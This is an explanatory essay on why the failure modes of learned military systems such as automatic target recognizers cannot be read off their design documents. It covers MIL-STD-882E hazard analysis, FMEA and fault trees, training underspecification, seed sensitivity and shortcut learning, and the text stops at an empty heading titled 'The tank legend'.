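# Why the failure modes of learned military systems cannot be derived from their design

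## How do safety engineers find failure modes in a design?

A learned military system is a weapon, vehicle or sensor in which at least one part, called a learned component, gets its behavior from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A typical example is automatic target recognition, software that assigns a class, such as a tank type, to an object in a sensor image. Engineers choose the component's general form, and a training procedure then fits its numerical weights to a collection of examples.

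Safety engineering for weapons is older than learned systems. Safety engineers try to find out how a system could kill people or destroy property before anyone fields it. They reason largely from design documents: the requirements, the architecture, the interface descriptions, the code and, for a learned component, the training plan. They list the parts, work out how each can fail, and follow the consequences. For a learned component, the documents describe the process that produces the behavior, but the behavior comes out of training, so an analyst can read them all and still not know how the component will fail.

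### Hazards, mishaps and the military standard

American weapons programs follow the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E. It defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event or series of events that results in unintentional death, injury, illness, damage or loss. For example, a bomb hanging over a ground crew with its release circuit already closed is a hazard because it could fall on them, which would be a mishap.

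The standard does not define "failure mode", which engineers ordinarily use to mean a specific way in which a part or function fails to do what it should. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a NASA manual, places the failure mode between a mechanism and an effect. For example, corrosion (the mechanism) makes the stem of a valve actuator bind (the failure mode), and the valve cannot open (the effect). These labels depend on the level of the analysis. For an engineer who studies the valve instead of the actuator, the binding stem is the mechanism and "cannot open" is the failure mode.

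They also distinguish a failure from a fault. A relay has failed if it does not close when it receives a voltage. If it closes at the wrong moment because an upstream device sent a signal, the relay has worked properly, but the circuit is in a bad state, which is a fault. One of their examples is a warhead arming device that closes too soon because of an erroneous signal. Software often causes faults of this kind, because the hardware does exactly what the program commands.

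MIL-STD-882E sets out a cycle in which a program identifies hazards, assesses the risk of each, chooses and verifies measures to reduce it, obtains a formal decision on the remaining risk from an official with the authority to accept it, and tracks hazards for as long as the system is in service. Risk combines severity with probability. Severity runs from negligible to catastrophic, and a catastrophic hazard is one that could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. Probability runs from frequent to improbable, with a separate level for hazards that the designers have eliminated. A matrix assigns each combination of severity and probability a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Removing a hazard through design ranks above guarding against it with a device, and procedures and training rank last.

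The definitions and this general process are mandatory. The detailed analyses are optional tasks, required only if the contract names them, and the contractor can propose the technique for the program manager's approval. One of these tasks is functional hazard analysis (Task 208). Analysts can use failure mode and effects analysis and fault trees for other tasks, notably subsystem hazard analysis (Task 204), which must cover component failure modes, human errors, single-point failures and failures that affect several parts at once.

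### Searching a design for failures

Functional hazard analysis can begin before the hardware exists, because it concerns what the system must do. Analysts divide the system into subsystems and major components, describe the function of each and of the interfaces between them, and ask what happens if a function is lost, works badly, or happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order. For example, the function "release bomb" can fail in at least four ways: no release after a valid command, release without a command, late release, and release before the arming sequence has finished. Analysts rate the risk of each failure, map each function to the hardware, software or person that will carry it out, and write requirements meant to remove the hazard or reduce its risk.

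Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts and works forward. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, describe the sequence: analysts list what each part has to do and the ways each function can go wrong, then record the effect, the cause and the existing controls for every failure mode. They score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. According to PTC's *RPNs*, a reference page on the car industry's version, 10 stands for the most severe, the most frequent or the hardest to detect. The product, or risk priority number, therefore runs from 1 to 1,000, and engineers deal with the highest numbers first. A few rows for a bomb rack, with invented scores, might look like this:

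| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release relay | Stuck closed | One of two barriers to release is gone | 9 | 2 | 7 | 126 |
| Release relay | Does not close | Bomb stays on the rack after a valid command | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| Arming switch | Closed when set to "safe" | One of two barriers to release is gone | 9 | 3 | 4 | 108 |

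The product is a crude guide. A lethal failure that is rare and easy to catch (10 × 2 × 2) scores 40, the same as a trivial one that is more common and harder to catch (2 × 4 × 5). The car industry replaced the product with a table of action priorities in its joint handbook in April 2019, according to Bioprocess Online's *Is It Time To Say Goodbye To FMEA Risk Priority Number (RPN)*. MIL-STD-882E does not use the product either, because its matrix has no detection score.

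Analysts can also put failure rates into an FMEA. Stamatelatos and colleagues work through an example with two amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In past experience with this type of amplifier, 90% of failures were open circuits, 5% were short circuits and the other 5% were spread across 28 other modes, such as a weak signal. An open circuit in one amplifier does no harm because the other keeps working, but a short in either one brings the system down. The example doesn't study the 28 other modes individually, so it assumes they all bring the system down too. Each amplifier then adds 5 in 100,000 to the chance of system failure for shorts and another 5 in 100,000 for the other modes, which makes a total of 2 in 10,000 for the pair. Because past experience shows how often the other modes occur, the analyst can set an upper limit on the system failures they cause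 without studying each one closely.

Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examine one failure at a time, so they miss combinations of failures. To find those, they draw a fault tree, which works backward from an accident to the failures that could cause it. Boeing credited Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the technique in 1962, and then applied it to the Minuteman nuclear missile. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, that analysis needed only three trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch.

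In a fault tree, the analyst writes the accident at the top and lists its immediate causes below it, then the immediate causes of each of those, until every branch ends in an event for which failure data exist. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur to produce the event above them, while an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

Suppose that a bomb can leave its rack without a command only if the arming switch is faulty and the release relay is stuck closed. On a given flight the switch is faulty with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The relay can stick because its contacts have welded together (6 in 100,000) or because its spring has broken (4 in 100,000). These two causes sit under an OR gate, and for rare events an analyst can simply add them, which gives 1 in 10,000. The switch and the relay sit under an AND gate, so their chances multiply:

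P(unintended release) = 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

All these figures are illustrative, and the multiplication holds only if the two faults are independent. Suppose water in a shared connector has a 1 in 100,000 chance per flight of closing both circuits at once. The analyst adds this fault under an OR gate at the top of the tree, and the total rises to about 1 in 99,000, roughly a hundred times worse. On the example scale in MIL-STD-882E, counting by flights, a catastrophic mishap moves from "improbable" to "remote" and its risk from Medium to Serious. The analyst can make this correction only if somebody has thought of the connector. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a fault tree contains only the faults the analyst judges realistic and does not model everything that can go wrong.

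### What the methods take for granted

These methods rest on premises that relays and valves satisfy fairly well:

1. The system divides into parts, and an analyst can study each part and its connections separately.
2. Each part has a known list of ways to fail. The list can end in a vague remainder, like the 28 amplifier modes, provided that experience limits how often the remainder occurs.
3. Written requirements trace to the code that carries them out. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) has programs trace safety requirements to the design architecture, to the hazards and to the implementation, and then analyze the code itself.
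4. Failure rates carry over from earlier use. A relay of a type that has flown for twenty years comes with a record.

These methods are already hard to apply to ordinary software. A program does not wear out as a spring does. A coding error is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the triggering input arrives, so two computers running the same program will fail together, and an AND gate between them barely lowers the probability of failure. The Department of Defense accepts that the failure probability of a software function "cannot be based on historical data". The standard instead uses the severity of the possible mishap and the software's degree of control over the hardware to determine how much analysis and testing the program needs. For the most critical software, it requires analysis of the requirements, architecture, design and code, along with in-depth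 safety testing.

Analyzing a design part by part can also miss accidents that happen when every part meets its specification but the specifications do not fit together. This is one reason some engineers prefer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from losses and unsafe control actions.

In conventional code, engineers can trace the link between requirement and behavior. If a release routine skips the arming check when a clock rolls over, some line of the program makes it do so, and a reviewer with enough time can find that line. The reviewer may well miss it, and large programs contain many errors that reviewers missed. But the code that causes the behavior is written in a language designed for people to read.

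MIL-STD-882E has been slow to cover components whose failure modes cannot be derived from their design. In a 2023 briefing, Green noted that the standard contained no guidance on artificial intelligence or machine learning. An amended edition labeled Change 1, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), came out that September. In 2024 DeLuca reported that a technical working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard, and that a successor, MIL-STD-882F, would follow if the responsible bodies approved one.

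### How a network is trained

Most learned components in this field are neural networks, which are long formulas. In a target recognizer, the formula takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. It does this by multiplying, adding and applying simple fixed operations, layer after layer, using often millions of numbers called weights. Programmers write the general form of the formula, called its architecture, but nobody writes the weights.

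To get the weights, developers collect training data, say 50,000 sensor images, each with a label such as "tank" or "truck". They start with random weights, at which stage the outputs are worthless. The training program runs a small batch of images through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. For classification a common choice is

loss = −ln(p)

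where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.11. If p is 0.1 the loss is about 2.30, so confident mistakes are expensive.

The program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes together make up the gradient. It moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

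new weight = old weight − step size × slope

It repeats this with the next batch, usually many thousands of times. This procedure, called gradient descent, uses only images, labels and a number to reduce, with no description of a tank.

Some choices in training are arbitrary, mainly the starting weights and the order of the images. A random number generator supplies them, and one number, the random seed, determines its output. Developers can reproduce the same network if they use the same seed, data, code and computing setup, but changing the seed gives them different weights.

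A network can also reach a low loss by fitting accidental details of its training images. To check for this, developers keep some labeled images out of training and use them only to test the network. If it classifies 970 of 1,000 of these images correctly, its held-out accuracy is 97%.

That figure is an estimate for images of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in the data. Engineers call the range and mix of situations the data came from the training distribution, and they call a network's behavior in different situations off-distribution. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its reliability estimates on an "operational profile", a description of how people will use the software, because the failure rate depends on that use. For example, suppose that 95% of the images show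 desert and 5% show snow, and that the network is right on 99% of the desert images and 59% of the snow images. Its held-out accuracy is 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 59%, or 97%. If the same network is used in a theater where half the images show snow, its accuracy falls to 79%.

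## What does a design leave for training to settle?

An analyst could not have learned from the design documents that the recognizer in the snow example would be right on only 59% of snow images.

Better paperwork would not help. Suppose the documents specify every layer of the network, list all 50,000 training images with their labels, define the loss and include the training code. Each item settles something and leaves something open:

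| Item | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The form of the input, the list of classes, the operations and the number of weights | The value of every weight |
| Training data | The right answer for 50,000 images | The answer for any other image |
| Loss | How bad each answer to a labeled image is | The choice between two networks that give the same answers on the training images |
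| Training code | How the weights change at each step | Where they end up |
| Acceptance test | The lowest held-out accuracy that the program will accept | Which images the network gets wrong, and which cues it uses on the rest |

The missing item is the function that the network computes, meaning the rule that gives an answer for every possible image.

Some failures follow from the design documents. If the classes are "tank", "truck" and "artillery" and the probabilities must add up to 1, the network has to spread its probabilities over those three even when the sensor is pointed at a school bus. Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School report, that a classifier with n categories must fail on an object of any other kind, unless one category means "none of the above" and the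 method properly supports it. An analyst can predict that failure before anyone trains the network. But the documents don't determine which label the network will give the bus, or how confident it will be.

Kroll and Berzins trace the problem to the specification. Conventional software has written requirements, but developers of a learned component define its behavior "inductively", by choosing a data set and a training objective, so testers have no explicit specification to compare it with. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (August 2025) see a similar gap. Their slides list source code that engineers can trace to functional requirements as a feature of the current certification approach, and contrast this with data-driven engineering. Engineers can trace the requirement "recognize tanks" to a folder of labeled images, but not to a particular weight.

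### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave this gap its usual name and definition. Let P be the training distribution, X an input from it, Y the correct label and f a trained model, which they call a predictor. The risk of f is its average loss over everything that P could produce:

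R_P(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so developers estimate it from held-out data. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many predictors that have nearly the same R_P(f) but behave differently on inputs from another distribution.

Under this definition, a procedure is underspecified only if training can arrive at different weights that fit the data equally well. In the journal version, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) also count validation as part of the procedure. Developers can therefore reduce underspecification by adding a test that the unwanted models fail, if they know which test to add.

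Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, describe underspecification as the difference between the information in a data set and the information the task requires. Their example is a set of photographs with cars in cities and birds in nature. A model can label them correctly from the object or from the background, and nothing in the photographs establishes that the labels refer to objects. They also trained models to answer questions about pictures while forcing each to rely on different features. Three gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data, although they used different parts of the picture.

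Teney and colleagues also propose measuring the share of all possible models that fit the data and disagree with one another off-distribution. Taken literally, this measure requires every pair of those models to disagree on almost every off-distribution input. Three models that choose between two classes can't do that, because at least two of them must agree on any given input. The measure is therefore less useful than the idea behind it. Their practical conclusion is that, without further assumptions, developers cannot use held-out accuracy to pick the model that will work off-distribution, and this doesn't depend on the measure.

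### A recognizer with two cues

A recognizer with only two weights is enough to show how this happens. Suppose it must tell tanks (y = 1) from trucks (y = −1). It receives two facts about each image: a is 1 if the hull has the shape of a tank and −1 if it has the shape of a truck, while b is 1 if the background is desert and −1 if it is a road. It computes a score

s = w1·a + w2·b

and answers "tank" if the score is above zero. In the training images every tank stands in the desert and every truck on a road, so a and b both equal y.

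With squared error, the loss on every training image is

(y − s)² = (1 − w1 − w2)²

Every pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore fits the training data perfectly, including (1, 0), which uses only the hull, and (0, 1), which uses only the background.

Gradient descent ends at a point on this line of perfect fits. The slope of the loss is −2(1 − w1 − w2) for both weights, so each step adds the same amount to both, and the difference w1 − w2 never changes. With starting weights of (0.3, −0.3) and a step size of 0.1, the first step adds 0.2 to each weight and gives (0.5, −0.1). The second adds 0.12 and gives (0.62, 0.02). The steps shrink, and the weights settle at (0.8, 0.2). A run that starts at (−0.3, 0.3) settles at (0.2, 0.8).

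Both recognizers score 100% on any held-out images from the same source. Suppose the enemy puts its tanks on roads and its trucks in the desert, so that b = −a. The score becomes (w1 − w2)·a, which is 0.6a for the recognizer at (0.8, 0.2), so it is still always right, and −0.6a for the one at (0.2, 0.8), so it is always wrong. If the developers draw both starting weights from the same continuous distribution, half of all random seeds produce the recognizer that fails. The design documents for the two recognizers differ only in the seed.

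Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* that if gradient descent fits a linear model perfectly under a loss of this kind, it reaches the perfect fit closest to the starting weights, whatever the step size. This happens because each step is a combination of training inputs. Here the only inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which lie on one line through the origin, so training can move the weights only parallel to that line.

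Real networks don't follow the rule exactly. Many use ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), the data affect which solution such a network reaches in a way that has no counterpart in linear models. The two-cue example therefore shows that an arbitrary starting point can persist through training and determine how a system fails, but not how often this happens in full-size networks. Measuring that would require experiments that train the same design repeatedly.

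A single picture of a tank on a road would settle the matter here. It has a = 1 and b = −1, so a perfect fit requires w1 − w2 = 1. Together with w1 + w2 = 1, that leaves only (1, 0), the recognizer that looks at the hull. The same picture can also serve as a stress test, because the recognizer at (0.2, 0.8) gets it wrong. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalizes this idea as the minimal stress test that decides between two candidate models. But someone has to think of the picture first, as with the wet connector in the fault tree.

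### When the data favor the wrong cue

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which good performance on the training distribution conflicts with the behavior the developers want. A small change to the example turns underspecification into structural failure. Suppose that dust and camouflage nets often hide the hull, so that a matches the label in only 90% of the training images, while b matches it in 99%, and the two cues go wrong independently. No weights now fit perfectly, and only one pair, about (0.08, 0.92), minimizes the average loss. With small enough steps, gradient descent converges to that pair from any starting weights. Every copy of the recognizer then always answers according to the background, and is wrong on 99% of images when the background reverses.

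The two kinds of failure need different remedies. When a procedure is underspecified, there is a well-behaved model with the same held-out score, and the developers may get it by changing the seed or find it with an extra test. In a structural failure, a model that ignores the background scores worse on the held-out images, so developers using ordinary validation will tend to reject it, and they have to change the data or the objective.

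Comparing several trained copies can reveal underspecification, because the copies disagree. When the failure is structural, the copies agree with one another but are all wrong, so the comparison is falsely reassuring. An analyst could predict this structural failure before training by counting how often each cue matches the label in the 50,000 images, but only if they already suspected the background. Experiments on shortcuts have found that suspecting a cue is difficult when no one would think to name it.

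### An epidemic and a random network

Even a model that is easy to understand can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues show this with a standard epidemic model that has two unknown numbers. One, β, is the number of people an infected person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. The other, D, is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D but not β or D separately. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, equally good fits produced forecasts whose peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

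A calculation with invented values shows why the forecasts spread so widely. In this model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is

1 − (1 + ln R)/R, with R = β·D

If the early growth rate is 0.1 per day and D is 1 day, β must be 1.1, and about 0.4% of people are infected at the peak. With the same growth rate and a D of 20 days, β must be 0.15, and the peak is about 30%. In a city of 100,000, the two models predict peaks of roughly 430 and 30,000 infected people, although they fit the first weeks equally well.

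More data of the same kind would only make the estimate of the growth rate more precise. To choose between the forecasts, epidemiologists need different information, such as how long individual patients stay infectious, or case counts from after growth has slowed. Similarly, a million more images of tanks in the desert would not establish which cue a target recognizer should use.

D'Amour and colleagues also analyze a random-feature model, which is closer to a neural network than their other analytic case. Its first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. Two such models with different first layers can have the same expected error on the training distribution. The researchers calculated which small shift in the average input would do the most harm to one particular model. This shift roughly tripled that model's expected error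 but did not do the same to a model with an independently drawn first layer. The harmful shift depended on the random draw, so a list of dangerous conditions for one trained copy need not hold for another copy of the same design.

### Three meanings of "cannot be derived"

The claim that failure modes cannot be derived from a design can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them is not equally strong:

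1. **No entailment.** The design documents are compatible with many different sets of weights.
2. **No prediction without training.** The full recipe, including the seed, determines the weights, but the only known way to find out what they are is to run it.
3. **No failure without a world.** Even someone who has the weights needs to know which inputs the system will meet before calling any of its behavior a failure mode.

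The two-cue example shows that, for at least some designs, the failure modes cannot be derived from the design documents, provided that the documents leave out the seed. Recording the seed helps less than it seems to, because computers round after each addition, so the result can depend on the order in which numbers are added. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run.

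Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, measured how the order of addition affects a small network that sorts 2,708 scientific publications into seven classes. They trained it 1,000 times with identical inputs, letting the order of addition vary in only one operation, and got 1,000 different sets of weights with similar losses. The experiment shows that a seed doesn't fix the weights. It doesn't show that the copies failed in different ways, because their outputs differed by only about four parts in a million on average. With deterministic operations the variation disappeared, but training took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18.

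The recipe therefore has to include the software versions, the hardware and the order of arithmetic. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), a documentation page for a widely used training library, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. But exact repetition is possible even for very large systems. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, describes training software that its developers built to be deterministic and reproducible to the last bit, with little loss of speed. So a weapons program can, at least in principle, ensure that its documents determine the weights.

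### Running the recipe to find out

An analyst who has the whole recipe must still work out what behavior it produces. For the two-cue recognizer, this only requires finding the difference between the starting weights. Nobody has a comparable formula for a large network, and small changes to the starting point can have large effects.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and trained both with the same data order and arithmetic. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the two copies toward different solutions. One of their checks was to blend the weights of the two finished networks, and the loss rose along the straight line between them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) summarizes an earlier finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing even one bit in the starting weights leads to a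 very different final model.

Kwok and colleagues found that this sensitivity faded quickly as training went on, and that networks already trained on other data were orders of magnitude more stable, although this varied a good deal between tasks. Many developers start from such pre-trained networks, so the seed may matter less for them than for those who start from random weights. Even when different seeds lead to different weights, the networks can compute similar functions.

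A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that any general method can predict the outcome of training. In *On the Computational Power of Online Gradient Descent*, Chatziafratis, Roughgarden and Wang (2018) studied training that takes one example at a time, repeatedly and in the same order. They constructed training data that make the weights carry out the steps of a logic circuit, with +1 for true, −1 for false and 0 for a value not yet computed. Even deciding whether a certain weight ever becomes positive is then PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists widely believe that some of those problems have no fast solution. The result covers networks with a single hidden layer.

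But it is a worst-case result. Chatziafratis and colleagues chose the data to be difficult, and the proof does not show that pictures of tanks are difficult in the same way. In one of their settings, the weights also stay close to a single point that an analyst could calculate, so only the fine detail is unpredictable. They think such a result is impossible for linear least squares, the kind of fitting in the two-cue example.

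More recently, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested actual predictions in *ArchitectureIQ*. They gave language models and human researchers the code for an artificial data set and three training recipes, and asked which recipe would score best. They kept only questions in which the same recipe won with all ten random seeds. Guessing would get 33% right. The best language models got about 76%, and the best of ten human researchers got 66% on a smaller set of 50 questions.

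These scores are well above chance, so recipes contain usable information about results. The predictors made much less use of the data. In pairs of questions where changing only the data set changed the winner, the language models' accuracy fell to between 46% and 50%. A predictor that ignored the data and picked the same recipe both times could score 50% on such pairs. Choosing the best of three recipes is also far easier than listing the ways the winner will fail.

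Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, come closer to forecasting particular faults. They studied training text that looked harmless but shifted language models' preferences. To predict the shift before training, they averaged a model's internal activity while it processed the text, added that average to its activity during test questions, and recorded how its answers changed. This took about a fifth of the computing time that training would have needed.

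Before training, one model named the panda as its favorite animal 13.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues predicted that training would raise this rate to 25.8%, and it rose to 30.0%. They predicted that the rate of naming Ronald Reagan as its favorite leader would rise from 9.4% to 22.0%, but it rose to 98.4%. They predicted that the rate for New York City would rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but it fell to 3.4%. They also reported the best result from a range of signal strengths, which makes the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because a forecaster doesn't know in advance which result is best. Still, some unintended behavior can be predicted before training on the new data if the analyst already knows which question to ask.

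Philosophers have a related idea called weak emergence. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* describes Bedau's account, in which a large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's starting state and dynamics. Critics such as Wilson object that this describes what people can know and not what the system is like. The objection makes little difference to safety analysis, because an analyst who can find out how a network fails only by training it has not derived the failure from the design.

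As with learned systems, nobody can predict in general what an arbitrary hand-written program will do without running it. Engineers deal with this by keeping safety-critical code simple enough for a reviewer to follow, and they can rewrite a routine that is too tangled to check. Developers can simplify a training recipe too, but a short, readable recipe may still produce millions of weights that no reviewer can follow.

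### What the weights leave open

A development program can also train the network once, freeze the weights and add them to the design documents. The design then entails the network's behavior, and anyone can predict its answer to any image by computing it, but the analyst still has to find out which answers will be failures in service.

An analyst can see that the recognizer with weights (0.2, 0.8) relies mainly on the background, but can't tell from the weights alone whether this is a failure mode. That depends on where the enemy parks its vehicles. If tanks stay in the desert and trucks stay on roads, the recognizer never makes a mistake.

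The failures of a relay depend on its surroundings too, but engineers can work from a fairly short list that includes heat, vibration, moisture and voltage. They have no such list for images. Even a grayscale picture 100 pixels square, with 256 levels of brightness, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Almost all of these are meaningless noise, and no document specifies which ones a sensor could produce. Kroll and Berzins use the distinction between closed and open worlds to describe this problem. A system that checks faces against a list of people allowed into a building has a bounded set of right answers, but a system that must identify anybody does not. Battlefields are mostly open, and the enemy has a reason to present things that the developers never photographed.

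Arguments about the safety of learned weapons rely on different parts of the claim. Someone who argues that an analyst cannot fill in an FMEA for a recognizer from its design documents needs to show only that the design does not entail the failure modes, which experiments can test directly by training one design many times. Estimating how often each failure will occur also requires knowing the inputs. Researchers who examine or test a trained network already have the weights, so they don't have to predict training, but they still have to decide which inputs matter. Researchers who study shortcuts have to decide this too, because a shortcut does harm only on inputs where it stops matching the target.

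The idea that prediction requires training is the part of the claim that matters most to people who hope to certify a training recipe instead of a trained network. It is also the part that better forecasting methods could weaken soonest. Analysts who use STPA can list "releases a bomb with no valid target" as an unsafe action without knowing the weights, but they need the weights and the inputs to work out when the network would cause it. An engineer who puts a simple monitor around the network can accept all three parts of the claim, provided the monitor can recognize a dangerous command independently of the network.

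## Why do target recognizers learn cues that nobody intended?

The hull and the background in the two-cue recognizer were equally easy to learn, so the starting weights determined which one it used. In real images one cue is often easier to learn than the others, and the recognizer then tends to learn that one whatever the seed. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) group many such cases under the name "shortcut learning". They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on held-out data from the same source, but fails when conditions change.

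In a simple demonstration, researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers put stars and moons in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to go by position.

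An analyst could have ruled out this shortcut on paper. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken it, because such a network applies the same small filters all over the image. Other shortcuts are much harder to foresee. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scans, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others.

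### Why the easiest cue wins

Any cue that separates the classes lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with the target. The usual loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and it favors whichever cue the network learns first. Its slope with respect to the network's score for the correct class is −(1 − p). When the network is undecided between two classes (p = 0.5), the size of the slope is 0.5. Once some cue has raised p to 0.99, the size is 0.01, so the pressure to learn anything else from that image is a fiftieth of what it was.

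Recognizers tend to learn strong cues before weak ones. Suppose the background fills more of the image than the hull does, so b is now 3 for desert and −3 for road, while a is still 1 or −1. A perfect fit requires w1 + 3·w2 = 1, and each training step moves w2 three times as far as w1. With small enough steps, training from (0.3, −0.3), which used to produce the good recognizer, now ends at (0.46, 0.18), and training from (−0.3, 0.3) ends at (−0.26, 0.42). If the enemy then puts its tanks on roads and its trucks in the desert, the two scores are −0.08a and −1.52a, so both recognizers are always wrong.

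Something similar happens in deeper networks. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain that in networks made only of multiplications and additions, gradient descent starting from small weights learns the components of the data one at a time, the strongest first. They compared it with Muon, a newer training method that learns the components together. Their training images showed a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also revealed the answer. Trained on identical data, the Muon network relied more on the pixel and less on the digit than the gradient descent network did. But when the pixel was made brighter, Muon learned the digit better than gradient descent, so neither method was safer in general. The choice of training method, which is in the design documents, therefore affects which cue a network learns, but its effect depends on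 how strong each cue is in the data.

Whether a recognizer learns a cue depends on the cue's simplicity as well as its strength. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a cue's simplicity by how many straight pieces the boundary between the classes needs. A cue that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a cue whose values alternate between the classes in five bands needs four.

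In one data set, each image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to give the right answer. After training networks on 50,000 of these images, the researchers shuffled one half among the test images. Shuffling the digits reduced the networks to guessing, but shuffling the photographs made almost no difference, which showed that the networks had not learned to use the vehicles. Combining several networks, or training on deliberately perturbed images, did not solve the problem.

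In another of their data sets, the networks relied on the simplest cue even though it could be right at most 95% of the time and each of the more complex cues could be right every time. That kind of shortcut lowers accuracy on ordinary held-out data too, but developers would notice only if they knew that a better score was possible.

All of this comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers used such data because they had no general, rigorous definition of a "feature". The paper provided one and established simplicity bias for networks with a single hidden layer. Using more natural images, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks trained on textures used a few coarse patterns, although many fine ones together predicted the label better.

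The bias is not inevitable either. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used similar collages of digits and photographs, and replaced ReLU with activation functions tuned for the purpose. One replacement steered networks toward the digits and another toward the photographs, although with enough training steps the networks came to rely mainly on the digits, the simpler cue. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also describes a way to get networks to use the photographs.

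Researchers do not fully agree on what the bias is. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several non-equivalent notions of simplicity. *Position* (2026) cites evidence that networks learn differences in class averages first and more intricate statistics later, but raises the possibility that networks actually favor patterns that are unusually common in the data, and that these patterns happen to be simple. Without an agreed meaning of "simplest", a safety analyst would find it hard to turn "the network will learn the simplest cue" into a prediction.

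### Predicting when a network will switch cues

Under controlled conditions, though, researchers can predict it rather well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as data compression. For N training images, the cost of a rule in bits is

cost = bits to describe the rule + N × bits per image to encode the labels using the rule

and they predict that training will find the cheapest rule. Suppose that "desert means tank" takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per image, while recognizing hulls takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The background rule is cheaper up to 3,000 images, and the hull rule is cheaper after that. This is the familiar advice to collect more data.

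But there may be a third rule, which identifies the individual test range from fine details and then labels the image by what was parked there. If that rule takes 10,000 bits to describe and leaves 0.1 bits of error per image, it needs the fewest bits in total beyond 90,000 images. More data would then make the recognizer worse on any new range, even as its held-out accuracy rose.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits, with color as the simple shortcut and small watermarks as the complicated one. The data-set sizes at which the theory predicted a switch had a correlation of 0.976 with those at which trained networks switched. This is good evidence that shortcut learning follows rules and that some failures are predictable from the data. However, the researchers had themselves put the cues into the images. To measure how complicated each cue was, they also had to train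 networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other cues.

### The tank legend

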